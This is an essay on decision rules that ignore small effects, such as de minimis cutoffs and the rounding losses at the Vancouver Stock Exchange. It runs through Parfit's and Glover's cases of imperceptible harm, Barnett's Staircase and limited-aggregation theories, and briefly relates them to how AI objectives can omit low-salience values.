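# Decision rules that ignore small effects, and what they do to AI objectives

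## What a cutoff drops, and when the losses add up

A cutoff, or threshold rule, gives an effect no weight unless its size, probability or certainty passes a set level. Regulators use cutoffs to decide which chemical risks to control, companies use them to judge whether a change to a product worked, and most people use them daily. The philosopher Martin Smith gives the example of driving, where he would ignore the risk of a fatal accident. Risk managers call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law does not deal in trifles.

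Nobody can estimate every consequence of an action, and a cutoff that excludes the trivial ones leaves more time for the rest. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007), a study of American risk regulation, argued that this is the most promising defence of cutoffs. A fully rational decision-maker with unlimited time would have little use for a cutoff on small probabilities, but a hurried official with partial information might benefit from one. In Adler's view, however, nobody had yet shown how to tell which cutoffs are worth having.

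Effects below the cutoff still happen. One decision may reduce something people value so slightly that ignoring the loss looks harmless, but ten thousand such decisions may eliminate it without any loss being counted. The values most at risk are those of low salience, which people care about but which rarely decide a single choice, such as quiet, privacy or variety of expression.

The problem arises wherever someone keeps a tally of good and bad effects. The standard example in public policy is cost-benefit analysis, in which an analyst adds up a proposal's gains and losses, usually in money, and recommends it if the gains are larger. In artificial intelligence the tally takes other forms. An AI system's objective is what its developers train or instruct it to achieve, and its reward is the numerical score its behaviour receives during training. An optimiser is a process that searches for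 whatever scores highest on an objective. An AI agent is a system that takes actions of its own over many steps, such as writing and running code, rather than only answering a question.

### Four kinds of cutoff

A size cutoff drops an effect because it is small. A household uses one when it leaves any expense under a dollar out of its budget.

A probability cutoff drops an outcome because it is unlikely. Adler's main example is the lifetime cancer risk of one in a million that several American agencies use as a dividing line. Writers disagree about what has to be small. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish versions that use probability alone from versions that use probability multiplied by severity. The choice can change which outcomes are dropped. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing a million people falls below a one-in-a-million cutoff on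 probability, but its expected loss is a tenth of a life, which few people would call a trifle.

A certainty cutoff drops an effect because the evidence for it is weak. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses roulette to explain how this differs from a probability cutoff. At a well-regulated casino, a player knows that the chance of the ball landing on 12 is 1 in 38. At an unfamiliar casino, the player may also estimate this chance, but the estimate partly reflects ignorance about whether the wheel is fair. Rethink Priorities finds it easier to defend ignoring tiny probabilities when they are uncertain in this way, because the evidence is often too coarse to distinguish between them.

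That defence has a limit, because an effect that is hard to establish isn't always small. Lundgren and Stefánsson retell the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of three substances that each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point. The background risk is close to zero for substance A, 1 percent for B and 10 percent for C. Investigators could identify the individual victims of A. With B they could establish only that about 5 deaths in 15 came from the exposure, and with C they could not tell the extra deaths from ordinary variation. A rule that counts only detectable harm would count A and ignore C, though both kill five people in every thousand exposed. Significance tests in statistics are also certainty cutoffs.

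An admission cutoff applies earlier and determines which effects are counted at all. Adler points out that a toxicologist could draw infinitely many curves relating dose to harm, but that analysts in practice consider a handful and give the rest no weight. Similarly, an analyst who never lists noise among the effects of a new road gives noise zero weight, and a developer whose objective for an AI agent never mentions privacy gives privacy zero weight. An admission cutoff can drop a large effect as easily as a small one, because nobody measures the effect first.

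### A worked example

Suppose a rule scores each proposal by adding up its effects on one main value and 60 minor ones, all in the same unit, but ignores any effect smaller than 0.05. Each proposal raises the main value by 1 unit and lowers every minor value by 0.02. The minor losses all fall below the cutoff, so each proposal scores +1 and is approved. Those losses total 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 units, so the true result is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. After 10,000 approvals, the recorded gain is 10,000 units, but the actual result is a loss of 2,000.

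The result depends largely on the number of minor values. A proposal breaks even with 50 of them and is worth 0.2 units with 40, so approval is correct in the second case, although the record still overstates the benefit fivefold. The example also assumes that losses on different values share a scale and can together outweigh a gain larger than any one of them. Philosophers call that assumption aggregation, and some moral theories reject it.

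In general, let eᵢₜ be the effect of decision t on value i, and let c be the cutoff. Over a run of decisions the rule drops a total of

D = Σₜ Σᵢ eᵢₜ, summed only over effects with |eᵢₜ| < c

and the true result is the recorded result plus D. If each of T decisions has the same small effect e on each of n minor values, the formula shrinks to D = T × n × e, which in the example is 10,000 × 60 × (−0.02) = −12,000. The cutoff limits the size of each dropped effect and sets no fixed limit on their sum, which can approach T × n × c, or 30,000 units here. Halving the cutoff to 0.025 would not help, because 0.02 would still fall below it.

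The direction of the dropped effects matters even more than their number. Suppose that each of the 600,000 effects is as likely to be a gain of 0.02 as a loss of 0.02, independently of the others. Most of them then cancel. The typical size of their sum (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of effects, so it is 0.02 × √600,000, or about 15 units. If every effect is a loss, the total loss is 12,000 units. An error of 15 hardly matters beside a recorded gain of 10,000, so a rule that ignored these random effects would be sensible.

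Between these extremes lie patterns that are probably more common in practice:

| Pattern of the 600,000 dropped effects | Average total | Typical deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| All losses | −12,000 | 0 |
| Gains and losses equally likely, all independent | 0 | about 15 |
| Gains and losses equally likely, but the 60 effects of one decision share a sign | 0 | 120 |
| 51 percent losses and 49 percent gains, all independent | −240 | about 15 |

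Even a slight excess of losses over gains among the dropped effects adds up. With 51 losses to every 49 gains, the expected total loss exceeds the typical random error after about 2,500 dropped effects, or about 42 decisions.

Computer arithmetic is a close parallel because a machine that stores a limited number of digits has to round. Ordinary rounding goes to the nearest number the machine can store. If a program keeps adding an amount smaller than half the gap between neighbouring stored numbers, each addition rounds back to the starting point and the sum does not change. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) calls this loss of small terms in long sums stagnation. Stochastic rounding avoids it by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average. For example, a value two-fifths of the way up the gap rounds up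 with probability two-fifths and down otherwise. *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (2026) describes how the errors then drift around zero like a random walk instead of building up in one direction.

The same method works on the 60 minor values. With a step of 0.05, each loss of 0.02 would be recorded as 0.05 four times in ten and as 0 the other six times. Over 10,000 decisions, the recorded minor losses would total 12,000 units on average, which is the true total, with a typical error of about 19 units. Each entry is still either 0 or 0.05, so the record is no finer than before, but the errors are no longer biased in one direction.

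### Three conditions for serious loss

Dropped effects do serious damage when they tend in the same direction, the decision recurs many times, and the rule never counts them in later decisions. Without a common direction, most of the effects cancel. Making the decision once loses 0.2 units in the example, which is a small mistake. If the rule added up what it dropped from one decision to the next, the loss to each minor value would reach 0.06 by the third decision and pass the cutoff.

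All three conditions held at the Vancouver Stock Exchange in the early 1980s. The computer scientist Robert Floyd described the case in an unpublished note, drawing on a report in the *Toronto Star*. The exchange calculated its share index to four decimal places and kept three. Staff dropped the fourth digit instead of rounding, which the newspaper called "lopping it off and forgetting it". The cuts always lowered the index, each by less than a thousandth of a point, and the index often changed as many as 3,000 times a day. After 22 months it stood 574.081 points below the 1,098.892 it should have shown, a loss of more than half.

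Floyd (1985), in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, checked whether the numbers were plausible. Cutting off a fourth decimal loses 0.00045 points on average, so losing one point a day takes about two thousand changes, which fits the reported traffic. He estimated that there were around a million errors. Rounding to the nearest third decimal, with exact halves rounded up and down equally often, would have left an error of a fraction of a point over the same million changes. The exchange calculated each new value from the shortened old one, so the losses accumulated until consultants corrected the index.

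Someone can eventually check a share index against its correct value, but quiet and privacy mostly have no such value, so a comparable loss of either could continue for much longer before anyone noticed.

Common direction is also the condition people most easily overlook, because they cannot see it in a single decision. An essay on small harms in The Philosophical Salon describes a hair test for drugs that could not distinguish use from exposure and that returned positive results for cocaine about one percent more often for Black employees. The essay argues that the case for treating such disparities as negligible would be stronger if they fell at random, sometimes helping a group and sometimes hurting it. It argues that they often fall on the same groups, across pay, hiring and testing, and that courts or employers who dismiss each one separately do nothing about the total.

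### The splitting test

The splitting test exposes many faulty cutoffs. It checks whether the verdict changes when one decision is divided into several smaller ones with the same total effect and the rule is applied to each. In the worked example, bundling three proposals into one gives a gain of 3 units on the main value and a loss of 0.06 on each minor value. These losses pass the cutoff, so the rule records 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 and rejects the bundle. The rule approves all three proposals when they are presented separately, so whoever decides how to package them in effect decides the outcome.

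Probability cutoffs can fail even within a single decision, depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random between −1 and some very large N. If there are a million possible results, the player risks one dollar at worst and wins almost $500,000 on average, so the game is plainly worth playing. Yet each result has a probability of one in a million, so a rule that ignores anything below, say, one in 100,000 ignores all of them, leaving nothing to evaluate. Pruss considers having the rule discard unlikely results only until their combined probability reaches the cutoff, but objects that this leaves open which results to discard.

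Rethink Priorities describes a more definite fix, which ranks the outcomes by value and drops only those at the very top and bottom. In Pruss's game, this would remove a few of the best and worst payouts and leave the value of playing almost unchanged.

Trimming the extremes doesn't help with a series of separate decisions, though. Rethink Priorities discusses a case from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in which an asteroid threatens all life, and a billion people could each fire a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires. If they all fired and the chances were independent, the probability of deflecting the asteroid would be about 63 percent.

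Lundgren and Stefánsson extend the same idea into a general argument against *de minimis* rules. Suppose, for illustration, that groups of up to a thousand people may ignore a fatal risk of one in a million per person. In a group of a thousand, the chance of a death is about one in a thousand. Across 5,000 such groups, the chance that somebody dies is more than 99 percent, even though every group applied the rule correctly. Applying the rule to the whole population would avoid this, but a regulator assessing a new chemical would then have to consider everyone it will ever affect and all the other chemicals people will introduce later. Using the cutoff would require so much knowledge that it would no longer save any effort.

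Not everyone accepts the conclusion. The risk researchers Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle as meaningful and useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The disagreement is partly about what a cutoff is for. A rule that fails the splitting test can still be a good shortcut when decisions are few or their small effects are unrelated. It becomes dangerous when decisions arrive one at a time and nobody is responsible for their combined effect, because the splitting then happens without anyone choosing it.

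Passing the splitting test doesn't guarantee safety either. An objective that omits privacy gives the same verdict however anyone divides the decisions, because it gives privacy no weight in either the parts or the whole. The test detects inconsistent treatment of an effect, but an admission cutoff consistently ignores the effects it excludes.

### Kahn's railway and Odum's marshes

The best-known account of small choices adding up to an unwanted result is "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", a 1966 essay by the Cornell University economist Alfred Kahn. His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway that had served Ithaca, New York. The train was the only reliable way into town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. Revenue fell short, and the line closed in May 1959, to the dismay of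 commuters.

Each traveller had been choosing how to make one trip, while the railway had to make one long-term choice about whether to run trains at all. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each pick option x and the market responds with the large outcome X, those hundred might not have voted for X if asked. As a test, he suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. The market had failed to the extent that these pledges exceeded what people actually spent on fares. His evidence that the pledges would have been higher was introspection about his own case, and closure would have been a mistake only if the pledges also covered the cost of running the trains.

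*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) extended the idea to the environment. William Odum, an ecologist at the University of Virginia, observed that almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of decisions about small tracts, without anyone planning it. Drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami, added one at a time, harmed the Florida Everglades. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked, though he cited no survey. He blamed the incentives of politicians, who find it far easier to rule on a single plot than to adopt a regional land-use plan. He wanted stronger decision-making at higher levels and more scientists who study whole systems, but expected neither soon.

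Kahn describes a different problem from the adding up of dropped effects, though the two often occur together. In the example of the 60 minor values, every decision does a small, definite amount of harm, the harms add up, and a more exact record would reveal them. Kahn's travellers may have counted every effect of a single trip. One ticket made practically no difference to whether the line survived, and Kahn thought it reasonable for each traveller to assume that the train would still be there next time. But their choices together affected which options they had later, until the train was no longer one of them.

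Odum's cases include both problems. Counting every lost acre, however small the tract, would have shown how fast Connecticut and Massachusetts were losing their marshes. In the Everglades, a count of canals and wells would have been less informative, because the harm from another canal depends on how much water the earlier ones have already taken away.

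## Whether effects too small to notice make a moral difference

The example of the 60 minor values depends on the assumption that a loss of 0.02 is a real loss. A defender of cutoffs could argue that if a new road makes a street louder by too little for any resident to ever notice, it may harm nobody, and a rule that records zero is correct. Yet enough such roads make the street clearly noisy. Moral philosophers have argued over this puzzle since the 1970s, mostly using invented cases with simple numbers.

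### Stolen beans and shared water

Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. A week later the bandits return with moral qualms, but they see that every plate holds 100 beans and that the pleasure of eating one bean is too small to notice. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They eat the same 10,000 beans as before and the villagers go just as hungry, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

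Glover thought that people who dismiss effects too small to notice confuse two kinds of threshold. Elections have an absolute threshold, a sharp line between winning and losing, and a vote that doesn't carry a candidate across it has no effect on who wins. A discrimination threshold is only the smallest difference people can perceive. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which makes the blackout longer even though nobody notices. For harms that come in degrees, Glover proposed a principle of divisibility: if 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each counts as a hundredth of that harm rather than zero.

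Glover hesitated over the case where only one household ignores the appeal to save power, so that the total effect never becomes noticeable. He was inclined to say that this household does no harm, even though the same act would be harmful if enough others did it too. He saw no paradox in this, because the value of an act can depend on what other people do.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) replaces the theft with a gift. In the Drops of Water example, a thousand wounded men lie in the desert in painful thirst, and a thousand people have a pint of water each. They can pour their pints into a cart, whose driver will share the water equally, so each pint gives every man a thousandth of a pint. Parfit supposes that once the cart holds a hundred pints, no man could notice the effect of one more. Anyone who gives imperceptible benefits no weight must then conclude that the other 900 donors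 have no reason to contribute, although their water would relieve intense suffering. An earlier version, in Parfit's *Correspondence* (1981), adds that much of the water would evaporate if each donor carried a pint to one man. A donor who counted only noticeable benefits would still carry the pint to one man, wasting water that the cart would have saved.

Parfit's Harmless Torturers case begins in the Bad Old Days, when each of a thousand torturers turns the switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. Each victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

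Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects on others even if those effects are imperceptible. He also thought it a mistake to ignore very small effects on very many people, or very small chances taken very many times, such as a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor component will fail catastrophically.

Most cutoffs resemble Parfit's Bad Old Days more closely than his more famous Harmless Torturers. A regulator that applies one cutoff to ten thousand decisions is like the torturer who turns one switch a thousand times. All the small harms result from its own policy, so no theory of shared responsibility is needed to connect them. In *Droplets of Detriment and Pint-Sized Profits*, Hormio (2024) makes a related point about individuals. She argues that philosophers have concentrated on single momentary choices, when the central question should be how people behave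 over time.

### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

Parfit supported his conclusion with a chain of comparisons. Suppose that a pain can become less bad only if the sufferer could notice the change. Then each man's thirst is at least as bad with 101 pints in the cart as with 100, at least as bad with 102 as with 101, and so on up to 1,000. If "at least as bad as" is transitive, his thirst is also at least as bad with 1,000 pints as with 100, so a full pint relieves it no more than a tenth of a pint does. That is absurd, so Parfit accepted that a pain can become less bad without the sufferer being able to notice. People make small mistakes about many of their experiences, and he thought someone could mind a pain slightly less without realising it.

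In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) finds it hard to believe that effects too small to notice make a moral difference. He imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, 778 of them on. The last switch raised the current and perhaps made the victim's neurons fire faster, but if the victim feels the same with 778 switches on as with 777, Kagan cannot see what extra pain there is to object to.

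Readers who agree with Kagan on this point can fall back on another explanation from Parfit, that each torturer acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering. In 1984 he recommended this explanation as the less controversial one, partly because of a case he called the Single Torturer. Only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in natural pain about as bad as 500 turns of the switch would cause. Pressing the button has the same effect as on an ordinary day, but many people Parfit knew thought that this torturer did nothing wrong. Glover's verdict on the lone household supports the same conclusion.

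Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, withdrew the recommendation. He asked how it could matter to the next donor whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from rain. The appeal to groups also depends on the effects of single acts. Someone who adds a pint to a full cart only makes it overflow and shouldn't count as a helper, but the only way to exclude that person is to ask what the extra pint did. Parfit also came to prefer counting an act's marginal effect (the difference one more act makes) to counting its average share of the total. The two can differ, as with the Everglades canals.

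Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, accepted Parfit's conclusion but considered his three main arguments for it weak. In these arguments, Parfit treats pain as the model for all harm, although a chemical can injure someone painlessly. He assumes that comparisons of pain are transitive but allows that people may be wrong about their own pain, so it is unclear how anyone could check that assumption. He also assumes that investigators can tell which acts belong to the harmful set.

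Polluters and governments can exploit that uncertainty by denying that the other exposures needed for harm took place. Shrader-Frechette's example is the American nuclear tests that exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of servicemen or their survivors claimed injury, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten, because claimants struggled to prove that all the necessary exposures had occurred.

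Shrader-Frechette's alternative is to count an increase in risk as a harm in itself. She cites an estimate that one rad of radiation, a unit of absorbed dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. Giving 5,000 people one rad each would then be expected to cause one cancer, whether or not anyone feels anything. This works well for radiation and toxins, where a small exposure matters because of the later injury. It is less obviously suited to noise or thirst, where the experience is itself the harm. For such cases, she suggests that an unfelt jolt brings the victim closer to the point at which pain begins, which assumes that such a point exists.

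### Harms with a hidden trigger

Some harms certainly have such points. Kagan describes a butcher who receives chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every twenty-fifth one leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know the count has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering the order, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 more chicken raised and killed, the same as if the butcher ordered each replacement individually.

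The philosopher Peter Singer had developed this idea in 1980. The size of the trigger doesn't change the result, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a harm of 1,000 also has an expected harm of 1. More generally, if n people act, gain a total benefit g and trigger a total harm B, each act has an expected value of (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the harm exceeds the benefit. A rule that ignores probabilities below 1 in 500 would miss the 1-in-1,000 chance of harm completely, as in the asteroid case.

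Mark Budolfson and Julia Nefsky object that the calculation does not work for every trigger. According to Barnett's summary in *No Free Lunch*, they complain that appealing to expected consequences often permits or recommends inaction where action seems called for. Budolfson's explanation centres on buffers. Shops and suppliers hold spare stock and throw some of it away, so a small change in sales may never reach the farm.

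Suppose a supplier cuts production by 1,000 birds only if weekly sales fall below 90,000, and sales follow a bell curve around 100,000 with a standard deviation of 2,500. The chance that one purchase determines whether the supplier makes the cut is then about 1 in 19 million, and the purchase's expected effect falls from 1 bird to about 0.00005.

The buffer lowers the chance that a purchase changes production because the shopper knows that sales are probably far from the trigger. If the supplier adjusted production at every multiple of 1,000 sales, the same uncertainty about the total would make that chance almost exactly 1 in 1,000. A supplier that reacts rarely may also react more strongly when it does, which partly offsets the lower probability. How much a purchase matters therefore depends partly on facts about each market, and assuming that every buyer causes an average share of the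 total effect can badly overstate it.

Nye and colleagues defend the expected-benefit argument for voting and for avoiding harmful products, arguing that a very small chance of making a difference often comes with an enormous benefit. Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, still doubts that one purchase more or less makes a difference for many products. Barnett has argued that the expected social value of a vote often exceeds its cost. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* replies that he accepts a key premise too quickly, but agrees that he has shown the usual dismissal of voting to be hasty.

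### Gradual harms and the paradox of the heap

The water cart case has no equivalent of the butcher who counts sales. In Nefsky's version, 10,000 donors each give a pint of water to be shared among 10,000 thirsty men, so each pint gives each man one extra drop. She maintains that a single drop has no chance of changing how anyone feels. If she is right, the drop's expected benefit is zero. Barnett uses the name No Small Improvement for the underlying claim that adding or removing one drop cannot, on its own, make a person's suffering better or worse. People make a similar claim about the emissions of a single car.

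Several philosophers, including Kagan, have attacked such claims with a version of the sorites, the paradox about how many grains make a heap. Suppose a traveller with no water is asked whether she is in pain from thirst, and she says yes. If No Small Improvement is true, one more drop never changes her suffering, so presumably she would give the same answer with one drop, with two, and so on up to a full pint. But she plainly wouldn't still say yes with a pint, so these philosophers conclude that No Small Improvement must be false.

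Nefsky replies that the argument has two versions, both flawed. The version about suffering treats an unsolved paradox as a simple proof. Parallel reasoning would show that removing one particular hair can make a man bald, a conclusion many philosophers refuse to accept. The version about what the traveller says is stronger, since her answer must change at some particular drop. But her reports may not track her sensations perfectly, so a change in her answer doesn't prove that her suffering changed at the same point.

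### Barnett's Staircase

Barnett looked for an argument that avoided long chains of comparisons and assumptions about what people would report. He first imagines sharing 5,000 pints of water among 10,000 travellers in the way that relieves the most suffering. A canteen holds at most one pint, so at least 5,000 travellers have some water. A pint is 10,000 drops, so taking one drop from each of them yields at least half a pint. If losing a drop never hurts, that water can help some thirsty traveller without hurting anyone, so the original distribution wasn't the best. A defender of No Small Improvement can answer that suffering is too imprecise for a best distribution to exist.

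His Staircase avoids that answer. Ten thousand travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. The canteen on step 1 holds one drop, the one on step 2 holds two, and so on to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom proposes that she move to the top while everyone else moves down a step. The other 9,999 travellers would lose one drop each, and by No Small Improvement none of them would be worse off. She would gain 9,999 drops and suffer far less. So the move should reduce total suffering.

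But there are still the same 10,000 canteens, each with one traveller. If all the travellers experience thirst identically, moving them between canteens cannot reduce their total suffering. Barnett concludes that one drop can make a difference to someone's suffering.

Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show that the problem is worse than Barnett suggested, and that three people are enough to produce it. They assume for simplicity that one drop makes no difference to a person's suffering but two drops do. The figures are drops of water:

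| Outcome | Carla | Bob | Alice | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Carla gains two, the others lose one each |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Bob gains two, the others lose one each |
| 1 again | 1 | 2 | 3 | Alice gains two, the others lose one each |

In every move one person suffers less and, by assumption, nobody suffers more. Such a change reduces total suffering, according to a principle that Carlson and colleagues call Pareto. So outcome 2 contains less suffering than outcome 1, outcome 3 less than outcome 2, and outcome 1 less than outcome 3. Outcome 1 would then have to contain less suffering than itself. Someone following a decision rule that ignored one-drop losses would approve all three moves and count each as a gain, even though everybody would end up with the same water they started with.

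The argument in the table applies to any three amounts of water. If the largest amount felt the same as the middle one, and the middle one the same as the smallest, but the largest still felt better than the smallest, the same circle would arise. Equal suffering must therefore be transitive, which critics of the sorites argument had refused to accept. If 100 drops bring any relief, at least one of them, perhaps the seventy-eighth, must reduce suffering by itself.

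### Imprecise suffering and group suffering

One reply is that suffering with n drops and suffering with n + 1 drops are not exactly equal but cannot be ranked. The one-drop losses in the table would then no longer count as leaving people unaffected, so the Pareto principle wouldn't apply. Carlson and colleagues find this unconvincing because things that can't be ranked usually differ in several respects, like two careers with different attractions, whereas these two canteens differ only by one drop of water.

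*Do tiny contributions make a difference?*, a 2022 reply to Barnett, relies on vagueness instead. It rejects both Barnett's view and the view that tiny contributions never matter, and proposes that in a range of cases there is no definite answer. This fits how people think about baldness and heaps. The proposal gives little support to a cutoff, though, because a rule that counted every indefinite answer as zero would again let the bandits eat all the beans.

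The other escape gives up the idea that a group can suffer more only if one of its members does. When 9,999 travellers each lose a drop, perhaps their suffering as a group increases although no individual's does, and this cancels the gain of the traveller who moved to the top. Carlson and colleagues compare suffering to understanding. Suppose Alice and Bob both grasp the same three aspects of the university system, and Alice forgets one but learns a fourth. Together they now understand more, although neither does individually. This view is attractive because, if suffering worked like that, a donor could have a reason to add a pint even though no individual would feel any better.

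Carlson and colleagues then rule this out with a case involving only two people. When one benefits, only the other remains, so there is no larger group in which an unfelt loss could be overlooked. Suppose 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects anyone's suffering. Dee and Ed start with 500 drops each. In a second outcome, Dee has 600 and suffers less, while Ed has 401 and suffers the same, having lost only 99. In a third outcome, both have 501. Compared with the second outcome, Ed has gained 100 drops and suffers less, while Dee has lost 99 and suffers the same.

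Each change reduces the total, so two people with 501 drops each should together suffer less than two people with 500 each. Yet each has gained only one drop, and here anything under 100 drops makes no difference. The same contradiction follows if it is indefinite whether amounts between 90 and 110 drops have an effect. Dee and Ed could start at 500 drops each, move to 611 for Dee and 411 for Ed, and end at 522 each. The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson has questioned whether the first change reduces total suffering, but denying that it does means denying the Pareto principle even for two people.

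Nefsky's own position avoids the dispute over thresholds, because she holds that a person can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. *What Is the Point of Helping?* notes that this would seem to reveal a reason to vote in national elections or to cut one's carbon footprint. Her view may explain why donors should contribute, but an analyst tallying the effect of each decision would still not know what number to enter.

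### From some drops to each drop

Barnett concluded that the travellers will suffer more if the donor keeps her pint. Carlson and colleagues think this goes too far. Their arguments show that suffering changes at one or more points between an empty canteen and a full one, but not that it changes with every drop, so a donor whose pint falls between two such points may relieve nobody's suffering.

But she will rarely know where those points are, so her position resembles that of Kagan's shopper. Suppose relief comes in 100 equal steps over the 10,000 drops in a pint, and she doesn't know how close each traveller is to the next step. Her pint then has a 1-in-100 chance of moving any given traveller up a step. Across 10,000 travellers, the expected gain is 100 steps, the same as if she gave the whole pint to one person with an empty canteen and relieved them completely.

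If all the travellers are alike, they will move up a step together or not at all, but the expected gain is the same. That gain would be smaller if she had good reason to think the next step was far away, as with the buffered supplier. Without such information, recording a hundredth of a step for each drop each traveller receives would give the right total for a full canteen. Each individual entry would be wrong, because a drop brings either a whole step or nothing. Recording zero would be right for 99 drops in every 100 but would leave out all of the relief.

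## Theories on which small claims are rightly set aside

A defender of cutoffs can accept that small losses are real, and even that Barnett's Staircase shows a single drop of water can matter, but still argue that some decisions should ignore small losses because of how they are spread. If a million people each have a headache, none of them suffers anything like a death, however large the total. Philosophers discuss this in terms of claims, where a person's claim is what he or she stands to lose if the help goes to someone else.

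### From the transmitter room to relevant claims

The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, during a widely watched World Cup match with an hour left. Waiting would not make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. Bertram doubted that most people would agree.

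Scanlon's verdict follows from his moral theory, contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people can reject a principle only on their own behalf. A viewer can complain about missing 15 minutes of football, but not about what millions of other viewers miss, so Jones's complaint only has to outweigh any single viewer's.

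Applied strictly, this ban on adding up claims goes too far. The encyclopedia describes a choice, based on Parfit's work, between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has a stronger complaint than any of the million, but few people would let the million suffer to spare him. Scanlon thought numbers should count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be morally "relevant" to the greater one.

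Frances Kamm defends a similar idea, the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) summarises it as the view that some gains and losses are too small to include in a decision when much more is at stake for others. If a rescuer can save only one of two dying people, and saving one would also cure a bystander's sore throat, Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide whom to save. Her reasoning, as Voorhoeve explains in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, is that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save a stranger's life. If each person has that duty, no number of sore throats can outweigh the life.

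Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned these ideas into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works in five steps:

1. Give a claim to everyone whose well-being is at stake.
2. Find the claims that compete, meaning that nobody can satisfy them all.
3. Rate each claim's strength, which rises with how much help would improve the person's life and with how badly off the person would otherwise be.
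4. Compare each claim with the strongest one competing against it, and drop it if it is too weak by comparison.
5. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims on each side and choose the larger total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a claim against death has a strength of 1,000, one against losing an arm 20, and one against a day's mild headache 0.01. A claim is relevant if it is at least 1 percent as strong as its strongest competitor. When one death competes with a billion headaches, the threshold is 10, so no headache claim is relevant and the rule favors saving the life. Without step 4, the headaches would have outweighed the death by 10 million to 1,000. When one death competes with lost arms, each arm claim is relevant, so 51 of them (1,020) outweigh the death.

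Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes that a person's smaller claim counts against a stranger's larger one only if she could permissibly put her own first in a contest between just the two of them. This test does not use a fixed percentage. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Most people think someone may save her own arm, or save herself from paraplegia, even if a stranger dies as a result. Kamm sometimes draws the line higher and denies that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, a conclusion Voorhoeve calls absurd if it is meant to guide a health service.

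Some evidence suggests that many people share Voorhoeve's judgments. In an online survey of 532 people, 64 percent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4 percent thought that both could. The respondents were mainly philosophy students and academics, so the survey is weak evidence about the wider public. Voorhoeve also cites the public outrage in Oregon in 1990, when officials ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness put capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis.

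### The case for adding everything up

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that if morality is about producing the best outcome, some number of headaches must outweigh a death. He reasons that one death is better than some large number of severe mutilations, which is better than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than that many headaches. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to find a misfortune so bad that no number of slightly lesser ones could outweigh it. Death is the most likely candidate, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe.

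Norcross adds that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year but make travel less convenient, and few people think it is wrong to go without one. A defender of relevant claims could say that drivers accept a small risk for their own benefit. Norcross answers that the dead include children, pedestrians and people killed by exhaust fumes, many of whom never accepted the risk or gained from it.

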